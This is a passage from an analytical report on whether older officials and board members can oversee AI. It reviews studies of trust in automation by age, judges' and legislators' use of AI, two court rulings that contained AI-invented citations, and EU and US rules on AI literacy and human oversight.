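The results also don't explain older people's low use of AI. If knowing less about AI were enough to make people keen on it, and older people knew much less, they would be among its most enthusiastic users. Either the age gap in knowledge is small, as the German tests suggest, or other influences, such as having no need for a chatbot, outweigh the effect of knowing less.

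### Age and trust

The most worrying evidence about older overseers comes from laboratory research on earlier kinds of automation. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research and concludes that older adults tend to trust and depend on imperfect automation too much, and that its failures harm their performance more than younger adults'.

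One suggested cause is that working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, declines with age. This could make it harder to notice a system's mistakes, keep track of earlier failures and adjust trust accordingly, or think of an alternative once something has clearly gone wrong.

If this is right, the problem is an age effect, and today's young AI users will have it too when they are old. It should also depend on the job. A driver has seconds to notice that a car's automation has failed. Working memory matters much less when the evidence stays available. A judge reading an AI summary, for example, can go back to the file, make notes and ask a clerk to check a date. An 80-year-old who has kept a demanding job may also have a better working memory than the average laboratory volunteer of that age.

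Older people nevertheless express more concern about some automation. Rovira and colleagues cite a survey in which 41 percent of older adults said they would be very concerned about riding in fully self-driving cars if no others were available, compared with 21 percent of younger adults. The laboratory work mostly covers less advanced automation than this, but a person can express distrust of machines and still rely on one too heavily.

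Rovira and colleagues gave 86 younger and 52 older adults short stories about a self-driving car, which succeeded in some and failed in others. Participants rated how much they would trust the car in each story, and trust fell when the car failed. However, the stories made every failure obvious, so participants didn't have to detect any themselves.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, note that Rovira's younger participants lowered their trust after a failure more than the older ones did. This fits the idea that older people are slower to adjust their trust. The difference could also reflect how people respond to fictional cars, whose crashes have no consequences for the reader.

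Cohn and colleagues studied something closer to today's AI, a simulated chatbot. They showed 1,485 American adults its answers to 20 questions on subjects from cooking to medication. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the chatbot least. Their odds of giving a higher trustworthiness rating were 36 percent lower than the average across the four generations, while the odds for people aged 43 to 57 were 24 percent higher. The oldest group, aged 58 to 77, didn't differ clearly from the average.

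The experiment doesn't show that young people are the most careful overseers, because every answer in it was accurate. Anyone who doubted an answer was doubting correct information. Both the youngest and the oldest groups gave the answers lower accuracy ratings than average, which in signal detection terms is closer to a false alarm than a hit. The younger participants may have been wise to distrust chatbots in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have distrusted wrong answers in particular.

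The results on checking answers are more encouraging about older people. After each answer, participants said whether they would look for confirmation elsewhere. Older participants were no more or less likely to do so overall, but they were more selective about what to check. With each standard deviation increase in age, the odds of wanting to check rose by 40 percent for answers about medication and 15 percent for other health questions, and fell by 24 percent for cooking. Younger participants were also relatively more likely to want to check travel tips.

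Checking most where a mistake would do the most harm makes sense for an overseer with limited time. A simpler explanation is that older people take more medicines and so have more reason to care about those answers. Participants also only said what they would do, and a person who intends to check a drug interaction may not do it, particularly if the chatbot's answer sounds confident.

### Recognizing AI-made content

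Some researchers have tested whether people of different ages can recognize text, images and audio made by AI. They gave participants both AI-made and human-made material, so they could measure d′ as well as suspicion. According to Cohn and colleagues' review of earlier work, a study of German speakers aged 18 to 64 found that older participants were worse at recognizing AI-generated audio, but age made no significant difference for images or text. In another study, participants aged 13 to 23 couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written text from human writing, though the older and better-educated among them did somewhat better.

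Neither study included anyone of retirement age. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (2026), which compares older adults with children, notes that little research has tested whether older adults can reliably tell AI-made images from real ones. The difference in audio might come from hearing loss as much as from unfamiliarity with AI. If so, better headphones would help older listeners more than a course on AI.

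Experience with AI may help a little. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) tested whether people could tell a chatbot's answers from a human's. Frequent chatbot users were better at telling them apart (they had a higher d′) in one of the two tasks but not in the other. People can also learn the skill, at least for images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a training session raised analysts' d′ by 0.36.

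Recognizing that AI made something is a different skill from recognizing that it is wrong. The caseworker in the fraud-detection example already knows that a computer produced the flag. He needs to work out whether the claimant has done anything wrong, and being able to recognize chatbots' stock phrases won't help him do that. Recognizing AI-made material matters more to a judge deciding whether a recording is genuine, because the dispute is about where the recording came from.

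### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether older people are as good as younger people at catching the mistakes of present-day AI. The table lists what the main studies can and can't measure.

| Study | Measure of AI knowledge | Was the AI sometimes wrong? | Main outcome | Compared age groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mostly experience and familiarity | Yes | Changing an answer, for better or worse | Yes, 18 to 93 |
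| Kahn and colleagues | Experience, familiarity and a short quiz | Yes | Following wrong advice | No, all 26 or under |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-report | Yes, on about a third of problems | Score, and belief about the score | No |
| Tully and colleagues | Knowledge test | Not the focus | Willingness to use AI | No |
| Rovira and colleagues | None | Yes, but obviously | Stated trust | Yes |
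| Cohn and colleagues | None | No | Stated trust and intention to check | Yes |

Together, these studies suggest that what people know about AI affects how readily they rely on it, though the relationship may not be linear. There is much less evidence that this knowledge affects how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones. The aircraft study found a hint of such an effect in one subgroup, and the cadet study found none after controlling for whether participants were cadets. There is better evidence that skill at the task itself helps, at least in making people right more often.

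The clearest warning about age comes from research on older kinds of automation. The aircraft experiment, the largest of these studies, found almost no difference between older and younger people in how readily they took AI advice. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, written for the MIT AgeLab, Yarza Navarro-Schär also considers it an open question how too much and too little trust in AI vary with age.

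A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit experienced caseworkers, some in their thirties and others in their late sixties and seventies, and test their knowledge of AI rather than ask them to rate it. Each caseworker would then review 100 AI summaries of benefit claims, 20 of them wrong, with the original files and about as much time as the job allows. Some errors would require knowledge of benefits to spot, like the back payment in the example of the four reviewers, and others would require knowledge of AI, like the invented letter. The researchers would count the correct and incorrect summaries each person rejected, and use those counts to calculate d′ and c.

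This wouldn't take thousands of people. Suppose that the researchers want to detect an age difference in d′ of 0.36, as large as the gain from the analysts' training, and that measured d′ has a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

2 × 2.8² × (0.6 ÷ 0.36)² ≈ 44

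Testing whether AI knowledge matters more for older people than for younger ones would require several times as many participants, including older people who know a lot about AI and younger people who know little. Finding enough caseworkers in their seventies would be harder than paying for the study.

Even this experiment would provide little evidence about the committee chair, who never reviews claims. In all the studies above, people judged individual answers, images or recommendations. A version for legislators could give them a set of vendor briefings, some with sound evidence and others with a misleading error rate, and let them question the vendor before deciding which systems to approve. It would be scored so that rejecting every system did no better than approving them all.

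## Who sits in legislatures, courts, agencies and boards, and what they know about AI

The ages of senators and judges are public, but few researchers have measured what they know about AI. Age is weak evidence that an educated person who still works is ignorant about AI, though commentators often use it that way. The age gap in AI use is smaller among workers than in the whole public, and the German tests showed little difference in knowledge up to the late sixties.

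How far officials lag in AI knowledge also depends on whom they are compared with. Nearly every legislator knows less about AI than the engineers at the companies a law would cover, and that would still be true in a legislature of 35-year-olds. Age accounts only for whatever part of the gap younger officials would close.

### How old legislators are

Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025) gives a median age of 64.7 for senators and 57.5 for House members when the current Congress began on January 3, 2025. Both figures were lower than at the start of the previous Congress. By 2026 the medians were 66 and 58, according to Census Bureau figures in Ground News' *Congress is getting older*. Most of the rise is probably due to the same members aging between elections, so the medians can rise during a Congress even if they fall when a new one begins.

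The Census Bureau compares the median age in Congress, 60, with the median age of the US population, 39.4. The population figure includes children, who can't serve. The median American adult is in their late forties, so the gap between Congress and American adults is closer to 12 years than to 21.

Some European chambers are much younger than the Senate, and one is older.

| Chamber | Typical age | When |
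|---|---|---|
| UK House of Lords | About 71 (mean) | 2024 |
| US Senate | 66 (median) | 2026 |
| US House | 58 (median) | 2026 |
| UK House of Commons | About 50 (mean) | 2024 election |
| German Bundestag | About 47 (mean) | 2025 election |

Europe's younger politicians may not explain why it legislated on AI earlier. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were 37 and 48 when they reached a deal with governments in December 2023. But the UK's House of Commons is also fairly young, and it passed no comparable law in those years. The House of Lords, the oldest chamber in the table, had a committee studying AI in 2017. The committee, whose chair was 68, published a long report in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The EU also regulates many other products more strictly than the United States does, regardless of who is in office.

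Elections don't usually replace an old member with a very young one. The 61 people who first won House seats in 2024 had a median age of about 50, and the new senators were about 54. The earlier estimate that an age limit of 80 would add nine chatbot users to Congress was generous because it assumed replacements would be between 30 and 49.

### What legislators say about their use of AI

In April 2026, during a hearing with the energy secretary, Senator Angus King, 82, asked Anthropic's Claude about wind and solar capacity on his phone, then questioned the secretary about canceled renewable energy projects. King told the news site NOTUS that he uses Claude "all the time" and trusts it more for data than for analysis. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026) includes interviews with more than a dozen Democratic senators who were trying out chatbots that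 week.

Senator Mark Kelly, 62, had tried to build his own applications with Claude, and Senator Brian Schatz, 53, had used AI to analyze funding requests from nonprofits. Senator Jeff Merkley, 69, said that exchanging about three sentences with a voice assistant years earlier "freaked me out". Senator Dick Durbin, 81, said he would be careful with chatbots "because I don't trust them completely".

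Bobic and Larreal write that younger lawmakers often know more about technology than their older colleagues, but don't measure this. Their interviews show whether lawmakers use AI or are willing to, rather than what they know about it, and a few striking cases at each end of the age range can't establish a pattern. The article also covers mostly Democrats, and senators who enjoy using AI may have been more willing to talk about it.

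The interviews are even weaker evidence of who would catch a mistake. King's habit shows AI fluency, and his caution about analysis suggests some critical evaluation. But a chatbot can also get figures wrong, and a senator has little time to check them during a hearing. Durbin's distrust could be algorithm aversion or a sensible reaction to invented facts. Schatz, who is nearly 30 years younger, is also wary and said that AI is wrong more often than people are.

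A degree in the field is better evidence of AI knowledge than regular use of chatbots. Representative Don Beyer, 76, started taking computer science classes at George Mason University in his early seventies to prepare for a master's degree in machine learning. He has also co-sponsored a bill that would require developers of large AI models to disclose information about their training data. Representative Jay Obernolte, 56, earned a master's degree in AI in the 1990s, and Representative Ted Lieu, 57, has a degree in computer science. None of the three is young or learned the subject by growing up with chatbots. They are only three of the 535 members of Congress, so they don't show what the typical member knows.

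Surveys of lower-level officials mostly ask how informed they feel. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They may have been right or just modest, since people's ratings of their own AI knowledge barely predict their test scores.

The questions legislators ask experts are another indirect sign of what they know. At the House roundtable in April 2026 where Maxwell Frost said he had no faith in the institution, most of the members quoted were under 50. According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min, James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons asked whether using someone's likeness in AI pornography should be illegal. Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL in his forties, asked whether "we might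 be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". These are reasonable questions, but none is about how anyone tested a system or what an error rate leaves out. A senior member with no technical background could have asked them all. Members at such events are also speaking to voters, so a simple question doesn't prove that the person asking it knows little.

Some barriers to learning about AI affect senators of every age. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices have chatbots such as ChatGPT but may not use the more advanced tools at the center of the debate about AI safety. The restriction is the same for a 39-year-old senator's office as for an 82-year-old's. Senators can try other tools at home, but they can't easily see how those tools would handle a Senate office's work.

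Many congressional offices want technical help. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) counted about 90 openings for 36 science fellows.

### Whether age changes what legislators do

Age seems to affect which issues legislators spend time on. James Curry, a political scientist at Notre Dame, told Roll Call (*Congress' wide age gap comes into focus*, 2026) that older members of Congress give more attention to less prominent issues affecting seniors, whatever the makeup of their district. Younger members are more likely to take up child care. Curry also said that a link between Congress's age and its overall effectiveness is hard to prove, because some of the most productive recent Congresses were also among the oldest.

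If the same pattern applies to AI, older members might neglect its effect on entry-level jobs while paying close attention to algorithms that deny care to Medicare patients. Their oversight would be uneven, but not necessarily weaker. The unevenness would come more from what they care about than from what they know, so a course on AI wouldn't change it.

Seniority would distort any comparison of older and younger members' understanding of AI based on how many AI bills they sponsor. Curry notes that long service brings committee chairs and leadership posts, which give members more staff and more control over which bills advance. An older member could therefore sponsor more successful AI bills than a younger one while understanding AI less. A fair test would compare members of the same party with similar committee posts and length of service. Many of those who entered Congress late in life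 would be useful for this test because they are old but not senior.

There is good evidence that legislators are older than the public, but not that they know less about AI than the public does. They almost certainly know less about it than the companies they regulate, mostly because their job requires them to vote on subjects as different as farm subsidies and submarines.

### How old judges are and how they use AI

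The median age of US federal judges reached 70 in 2023, and one in ten was 85 or older, according to Maryland Today's *America's Graying Judiciary* (2024). Federal judges have no retirement age. The figures appear to include judges on senior status, who keep their full pay but can take as little as a quarter of the normal caseload.

The best evidence on judges' use of AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in active service, leaving out those on senior status. In December 2025, 112 of the 502 replied.

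| How often judges use AI tools at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

The survey left out many of the oldest judges and had no question about age, so these sources don't show whether 70-year-old judges use AI at these rates.

Judges who replied seem to use AI more than the older public does. About 74 percent used it at least occasionally outside work, whereas about a third of Americans aged 50 and over use chatbots, on the Pew figures. The comparison is loose, because the judges' survey didn't define AI and some may have been thinking of the summaries above search results. Judges who use AI may also have been more willing to answer. If the 390 who didn't reply had used AI at work at only half the rate of those who did, the share for the whole sample would be

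0.223 × 61.6% + 0.777 × 30.8% ≈ 38%

instead of about 62 percent. That would still be a lot of AI use for a profession with a reputation for caution.

Some judges may not recognize AI when they use it. About half of the judges surveyed said they didn't use AI in their work, but 15 of them had just reported using at least one AI tool from a list, and three of those 15 did so every week. They may have answered carelessly, or they may not count an AI feature inside a familiar legal database as AI.

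The survey also allows a rough comparison between judges and their staff, most of whom are probably much younger. Thirty percent of judges said they used AI for legal research, and about 40 percent said that others in their chambers did. That gap of about 10 points is small for an age difference that is often 30 years or more. Judges' own policies probably explain part of this, since clerks can't openly use AI if their judge bans it. Judges may also not know what their clerks do, as several admitted, so the real gap could be larger.

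The kind of work judges do may also affect how much they use AI. Thirty-two percent of bankruptcy judges used AI at least weekly, compared with 22 percent of magistrate judges and 14 percent of district judges. The sample included only 31 bankruptcy judges and 43 district judges, so the difference between them could be due to chance. It could also partly reflect age, because district judges serve for life and may be older than bankruptcy and magistrate judges, who serve fixed terms.

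Reports about enthusiasts can give a different impression. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Florida described using an AI tool in the middle of a hearing, much as King had. Every judge in a National Center for State Courts study used generative AI, but the researchers had picked early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

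### What judges know about AI's mistakes

Many of the judges who added comments to the survey by Jaitley and colleagues mentioned cases invented by AI. One judge's law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI-written transcript summary that included a witness who never testified.

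A judge who has read about fake citations knows to look citations up in a legal database, but a witness invented in a transcript summary is harder to catch. To find that mistake, someone has to read the transcript, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

One judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time admitted to being unlikely to spot fake cases cited in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. The judge clearly understood the problem, and knowing more about AI wouldn't reduce the caseload.

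Research on aging gives a more specific reason to worry about the oldest judges. Ryan Black, Ryan Owens and Patrick Wohlfarth studied thousands of opinions from federal appeals courts and found that older judges were more likely to copy language word for word from lawyers' briefs, seemed to rely more on their clerks, and were more easily swayed by colleagues on the same panel. Maryland Today reports that in one court, judges of about 75 took an average of 101 days to circulate an opinion, compared with 46 days for judges of about 50.

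If a brief contains a quotation that an AI invented, a judge who copies from the brief may repeat it in a ruling. A judge who leaves more of the writing to clerks also has to trust how they wrote it. The research didn't measure either risk, because it covers decades before anyone wrote briefs with AI. But it suggests that cognitive aging could affect oversight by changing how carefully a judge reads, even if the judge knows as much about AI as anyone else.

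### Two rulings with AI errors

In the summer of 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both what had happened, and their answers show how the mistakes moved through each judge's office.

The first case, in New Jersey, was a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025) listed three kinds of error in Judge Julien Neals's opinion: quotations the defendants said they had never made, quotations attributed to earlier decisions that didn't contain them, and wrong outcomes for real cases. The second was a challenge to a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public education. Between them, the two rulings also misquoted state law and named people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses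 Owning Up to AI Use*.

| | New Jersey, Judge Neals | Mississippi, Judge Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to help draft the order |
| Rule in the judge's office | A spoken ban on generative AI | None mentioned |
| Check that failed | The office skipped its usual review and citation check | The same |
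| Who raised the errors | The defendants' lawyers | The defendants' lawyers |
| Time from ruling to correction or complaint | 22 days to the lawyers' letter | 3 days to a replacement order |

Both judges blamed the release of an early draft. Neals (2025) wrote that every opinion normally goes through several levels of review before the court publishes it, and that this one had not. Wingate (2025) gave almost the same explanation and called it "a lapse in human oversight". But The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings, and neither judge explained in his letter how an unreviewed draft came to be signed. If a judge read the draft before signing it, that check also failed.

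Wingate was 78 and Neals about 60, but in both offices someone junior used the tool, and the judge's review, which should have caught the errors, didn't take place. Under the age argument, we would instead expect an older official to have trusted a machine that a younger one would have doubted. Neals evidently knew enough about the risk to have banned AI, but an intern broke the ban and nobody checked the work. Both cases fit the finding that junior professionals can be comfortable with AI without knowing how to guard against its mistakes, although two cases can't show how common this is.

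Grassley, who at 92 was the oldest member of Congress, was unimpressed by the explanations. He told the Senate that a lawyer can't excuse a brief full of errors by blaming a paralegal, and that judges should meet the same standard, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. His questioning was effective. He presumably had help from his committee's staff, and his letters asked who had done what, a question that takes no technical knowledge of AI to ask.

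Wingate's new rules don't require much either. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from a legal database and attach it. A fake case would stand out because staff couldn't find it to print. The New Jersey opinion gave the wrong outcomes for real cases, and those errors would be harder to catch because someone would have to read the cases.

Checking every citation matters because spot checks miss a lot. Wagstaff quotes a news report about lawyers who confirmed that their first few citations were accurate and assumed the rest were too. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and three are fake. A lawyer who checks five at random has about a 40 percent chance of seeing only real ones:

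(17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.40

Drafts written with an AI tool need checking even when the tool's error rate is low. *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that a Perplexity spokesperson told FedScoop the tool had been "1.84% inaccurate" that day. If that meant each statement independently had a 1.84 percent chance of being wrong, a draft with 50 statements from the tool would have about a 60 percent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.9816⁵⁰).

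Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The errors didn't change the result, though they could have misled anyone who relied on the original opinion. The Mississippi case went on for more than a year. In October 2026, an appeals court canceled Wingate's later injunction against the state law and ordered that another judge take over, according to Robinson (2026), *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

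Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in other rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent judges interim guidance on July 31, 2025, after both rulings were issued. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. The office told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track how often judges act against AI errors in lawyers' filings. By early 2026, one public database listed 891 legal decisions that mentioned problems with generative AI, most of them about filings by lawyers or people representing themselves. Judges, including elderly ones, evidently catch many such errors, but the database can't include errors that nobody noticed.

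Active judges probably know at least as much about AI as other people their age, and many are aware of its best-known weakness. They may well know less than their clerks about how to use AI. But in these two cases, the clerk's and intern's familiarity with AI caused the trouble, and someone who had never used a chatbot could have prevented it with a routine check.

### Public agencies

Government agencies have an older workforce than most employers, at least in the United States. Before the job cuts of 2025, about 9 percent of federal employees were under 30, compared with more than 20 percent of all American workers. In the late 2010s, the federal government had several times as many IT specialists over 60 as under 30.

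This should make little difference to how many federal employees use AI at work, because the government has plenty of people aged 30 to 49, who use chatbots on the job about as much as younger workers do. The table applies Pew's rates to approximate age profiles of the two workforces.

| Age | Use chatbots at work (Pew) | Share of federal workforce | Share of all US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 41% | 9% | 23% |
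| 30–49 | 43% | 48% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 29% | 38% | 26% |
| 65 and over | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| **Expected use** | | **36%** | **37%** |

The older workforce lowers expected use by only about one percentage point. Actual use could differ much more, though mainly for reasons other than age. Agencies restrict which tools their staff may use, and many federal jobs, such as guarding prisoners, offer few uses for a chatbot.

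The shortage of specialists is a bigger problem than the shortage of young people. In March 2025 the federal government closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped agencies buy and build software. Early that year it dismissed many probationary employees, including some of the AI specialists the previous administration had just recruited. The federal workforce shrank by roughly 300,000 during 2025. In December the government announced a program to hire about 1,000 technologists, mainly early in their careers, for terms of about two years. They may understand AI well, but they will know little at first about benefits rules or tax law, and many will leave soon after learning them.

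European figures cover skills and professions more than age. The EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under the AI Act, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technologists, lawyers and economists. In the UK, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a 2024 report on AI, and 70 percent said a lack of skills was a barrier to using it. Because the audit office didn't test individual officials, the survey can't show whether younger civil servants have the missing skills.

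Whoever buys an AI system for an agency should ask for its error rates before signing the contract. If nobody at the agency can interpret them, replacing an older buyer with a younger generalist won't help. Salaries are a more likely reason than age for the shortage of people with this expertise, because AI companies pay experienced specialists far more than most governments can.

### Company boards

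Directors of large companies are about as old as senators. Independent directors of S&P 500 companies, which are among the largest listed in the United States, are about 63 on average, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. A board can hire and dismiss the chief executive, so it has more direct power over a company's AI than most outside overseers.

There is some direct evidence that boards lack AI knowledge, though much of it is self-reported. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of nearly 700 directors and executives around the world, 66 percent said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79 percent a year earlier. Directors' ages can't have changed enough in a year to explain the improvement, so boards either learned something or became more confident. Deloitte sells advice on AI, which gives it an interest in finding that boards know too little.

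ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, found that about a fifth of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one director with AI expertise in 2024. A typical board has about 11 members, so if each of those companies had only one such director, these directors would make up about 2 percent of all S&P 500 directors (0.2 ÷ 11). The true share could be higher, since some boards have several and others don't disclose the expertise they have. It could also be lower, because companies like to impress investors and nobody tests the claims in directors' biographies.

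Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT examined the biographies of directors at large American companies for a 2019 study of broad digital knowledge. They classified 24 percent of boards as digitally savvy, meaning that at least three directors had relevant experience, and found that companies with such boards performed better financially. That may be because successful companies find it easier to recruit these directors. Financial performance is also a poor measure of oversight, because a company can make money from a system that treats its customers unfairly.

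Younger directors probably have more experience with AI on average, but partly because of how boards choose them. A company looking for technical knowledge may recruit a 45-year-old software executive, while one looking for financial experience may recruit a 65-year-old retired chief executive. The difference in what these two know about AI comes from their careers, and a 45-year-old lawyer might know no more about it than the retired executive.

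The premise that overseers know less than those they oversee probably fits boards better than courts. Directors work part-time, and most of what they learn about a company's AI comes from the managers whose decisions they are supposed to question. A board can narrow this knowledge gap by appointing one director who understands AI or paying for an independent audit, without replacing its other directors with younger people.

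## Whether training and legal duties produce capable overseers

An agency with hundreds of caseworkers needs each of them to catch wrong AI outputs, whereas a board can rely on one director who understands AI. Lawmakers usually respond by requiring training. In some experiments, warnings and short lessons have helped people reject bad AI advice, mostly on tasks where they could see the right answer for themselves. European law requires employers to support staff training but doesn't require them to check whether it works.

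### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with what overseers know and can do.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organizations that develop or use AI | Support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can understand, override and stop | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
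| 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and support them | The same dates |

The 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions on benefits, hiring and credit. The 2028 date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. Of Articles 4, 14 and 26, only Article 4 is in effect in December 2026.

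The delay and the new wording come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that is formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Some systems have more time to comply. A welfare agency whose fraud detector is already in use in December 2027, for example, has until August 2030, unless someone significantly changes the detector's design.

The original Article 4, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX GmbH, required organizations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending regulation, the old duty burdened smaller companies. The European Commission had first proposed dropping the duty on companies and having governments encourage AI literacy instead. A&O Shearman's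 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the final version an "obligation of means", so organizations must make an effort but don't have to achieve a result.

Germany's Federal Network Agency says in its guidance *AI Literacy* that organizations need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It advises them to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. An agency could probably satisfy Article 4 with a well-documented online course suited to its staff and systems, even if its caseworkers caught no more errors than before. The old version of Article 4 didn't define "sufficient" or require a test either, so the change weakened a duty that was already vague.

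Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that focusing on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. Developers who add on-screen warnings still have no control over a caseworker's workload.

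The European Commission's *Article 26* covers more of what the caseworker needs. It requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but it doesn't specify how to establish that competence.

None of the three articles mentions age or requires a test, but Article 4 requires organizations to consider people's knowledge, experience, education and training. Someone who has never used AI may therefore need a different course from someone who uses it daily, whatever their ages.

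### American measures

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 4. Its federal measures cover particular groups.

| Measure | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training Act (2022) | Federal staff who buy and manage technology | Law |
| White House budget office memo on agencies' use of AI (April 2025) | Federal staff who operate "high-impact" AI | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
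| Executive order on AI education (April 2025) | Mainly school pupils and teachers | Issued |
| AI Literacy Act (introduced 2023) | The public, through digital skills grants | Lapsed without passing |

The memo calls for assessment as well as training, so it comes closer than Article 4 to requiring proof of competence, though it doesn't prescribe a test. It also covers the people who act on AI outputs, while the AI Training Act is mainly for those who buy the systems. Both kinds of training matter, since a buyer who knows which error rates to request can prevent problems that no reviewer could fix later.

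The Digital Equity Act of 2021 named people aged 60 and over among the groups its grants should help, but the Trump administration moved to end the grants in May 2025. None of the measures in the table requires members of Congress to learn about AI.

### Whether a warning helps

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested one of the briefest kinds of training, a sentence or two shown before the task. Participants played doctors who had to spot an invented disease in pictures of tissue. For half of them, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest, if it had more light cells than dark. Participants first had to show in practice rounds that they could apply their rule.

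An AI system then advised them on 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with the same 60/40 split between the two colors, and right on ten mirror-image samples that should have been about as hard. Comparing the two sets helps show whether a warning improved people's judgment or just made them more suspicious.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on mirror-image samples, when it was right |
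|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | 80 percent of its advice is correct | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 20 percent of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 6% |

The warned groups followed wrong advice much less often and rejected right advice only slightly more often, if at all. Calculated from these group averages, d′ (how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones) was about 0.4 higher with a warning in both experiments. The intelligence analysts gained about as much from training in recognizing AI-made images.

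The first experiment had only 175 participants, so its detailed results are less certain. The group told about the 20 percent error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the rounds with AI. The difference between the groups told "20 percent wrong" and "80 percent correct" could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that the wording matters.

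The uninformed group later estimated that about 22 percent of the AI's advice had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17 percent, but its members had followed the wrong advice most often. People can know roughly how often a system fails and still not doubt it when it is wrong. This is a problem for a law that calls for overseers to "remain aware" of their own bias.

Participants also kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. When they classified more samples without help in the second experiment, those who had read no warning made errors about 28 percent of the time on the type of sample the AI had got wrong, compared with about 14 percent for the warned group. An overseer who works with a biased system for months might come to share its bias.

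In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group who read the warning but had no AI. This group made fewer errors than the people who had AI advice, so the warning reduced the harm from the advice but didn't fully undo it. The result doesn't mean that agencies should stop using AI, because this system was designed to be wrong about something people could see for themselves.

Participants' average age was about 18 in the first experiment and about 31 in the second, so the results provide little evidence about older people. The task was also simpler than most oversight. A warning prompted people to look at the cells, where they could usually see the answer. A caseworker who reads that a fraud detector makes mistakes still has to know how to recognize a wrongly flagged case.

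### Whether lessons about AI help

Trials of other lessons have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot set up to change their political views. A short warning that chatbots can be told to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in people's beliefs by about 48 percent. It didn't significantly lower their trust in AI generally.

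That would help a legislator who asks a chatbot about a bill without knowing who wrote its instructions. But people can resist persuasion by ignoring a chatbot's sound arguments as well as by catching its errors, and the size of the change in belief can't distinguish the two.

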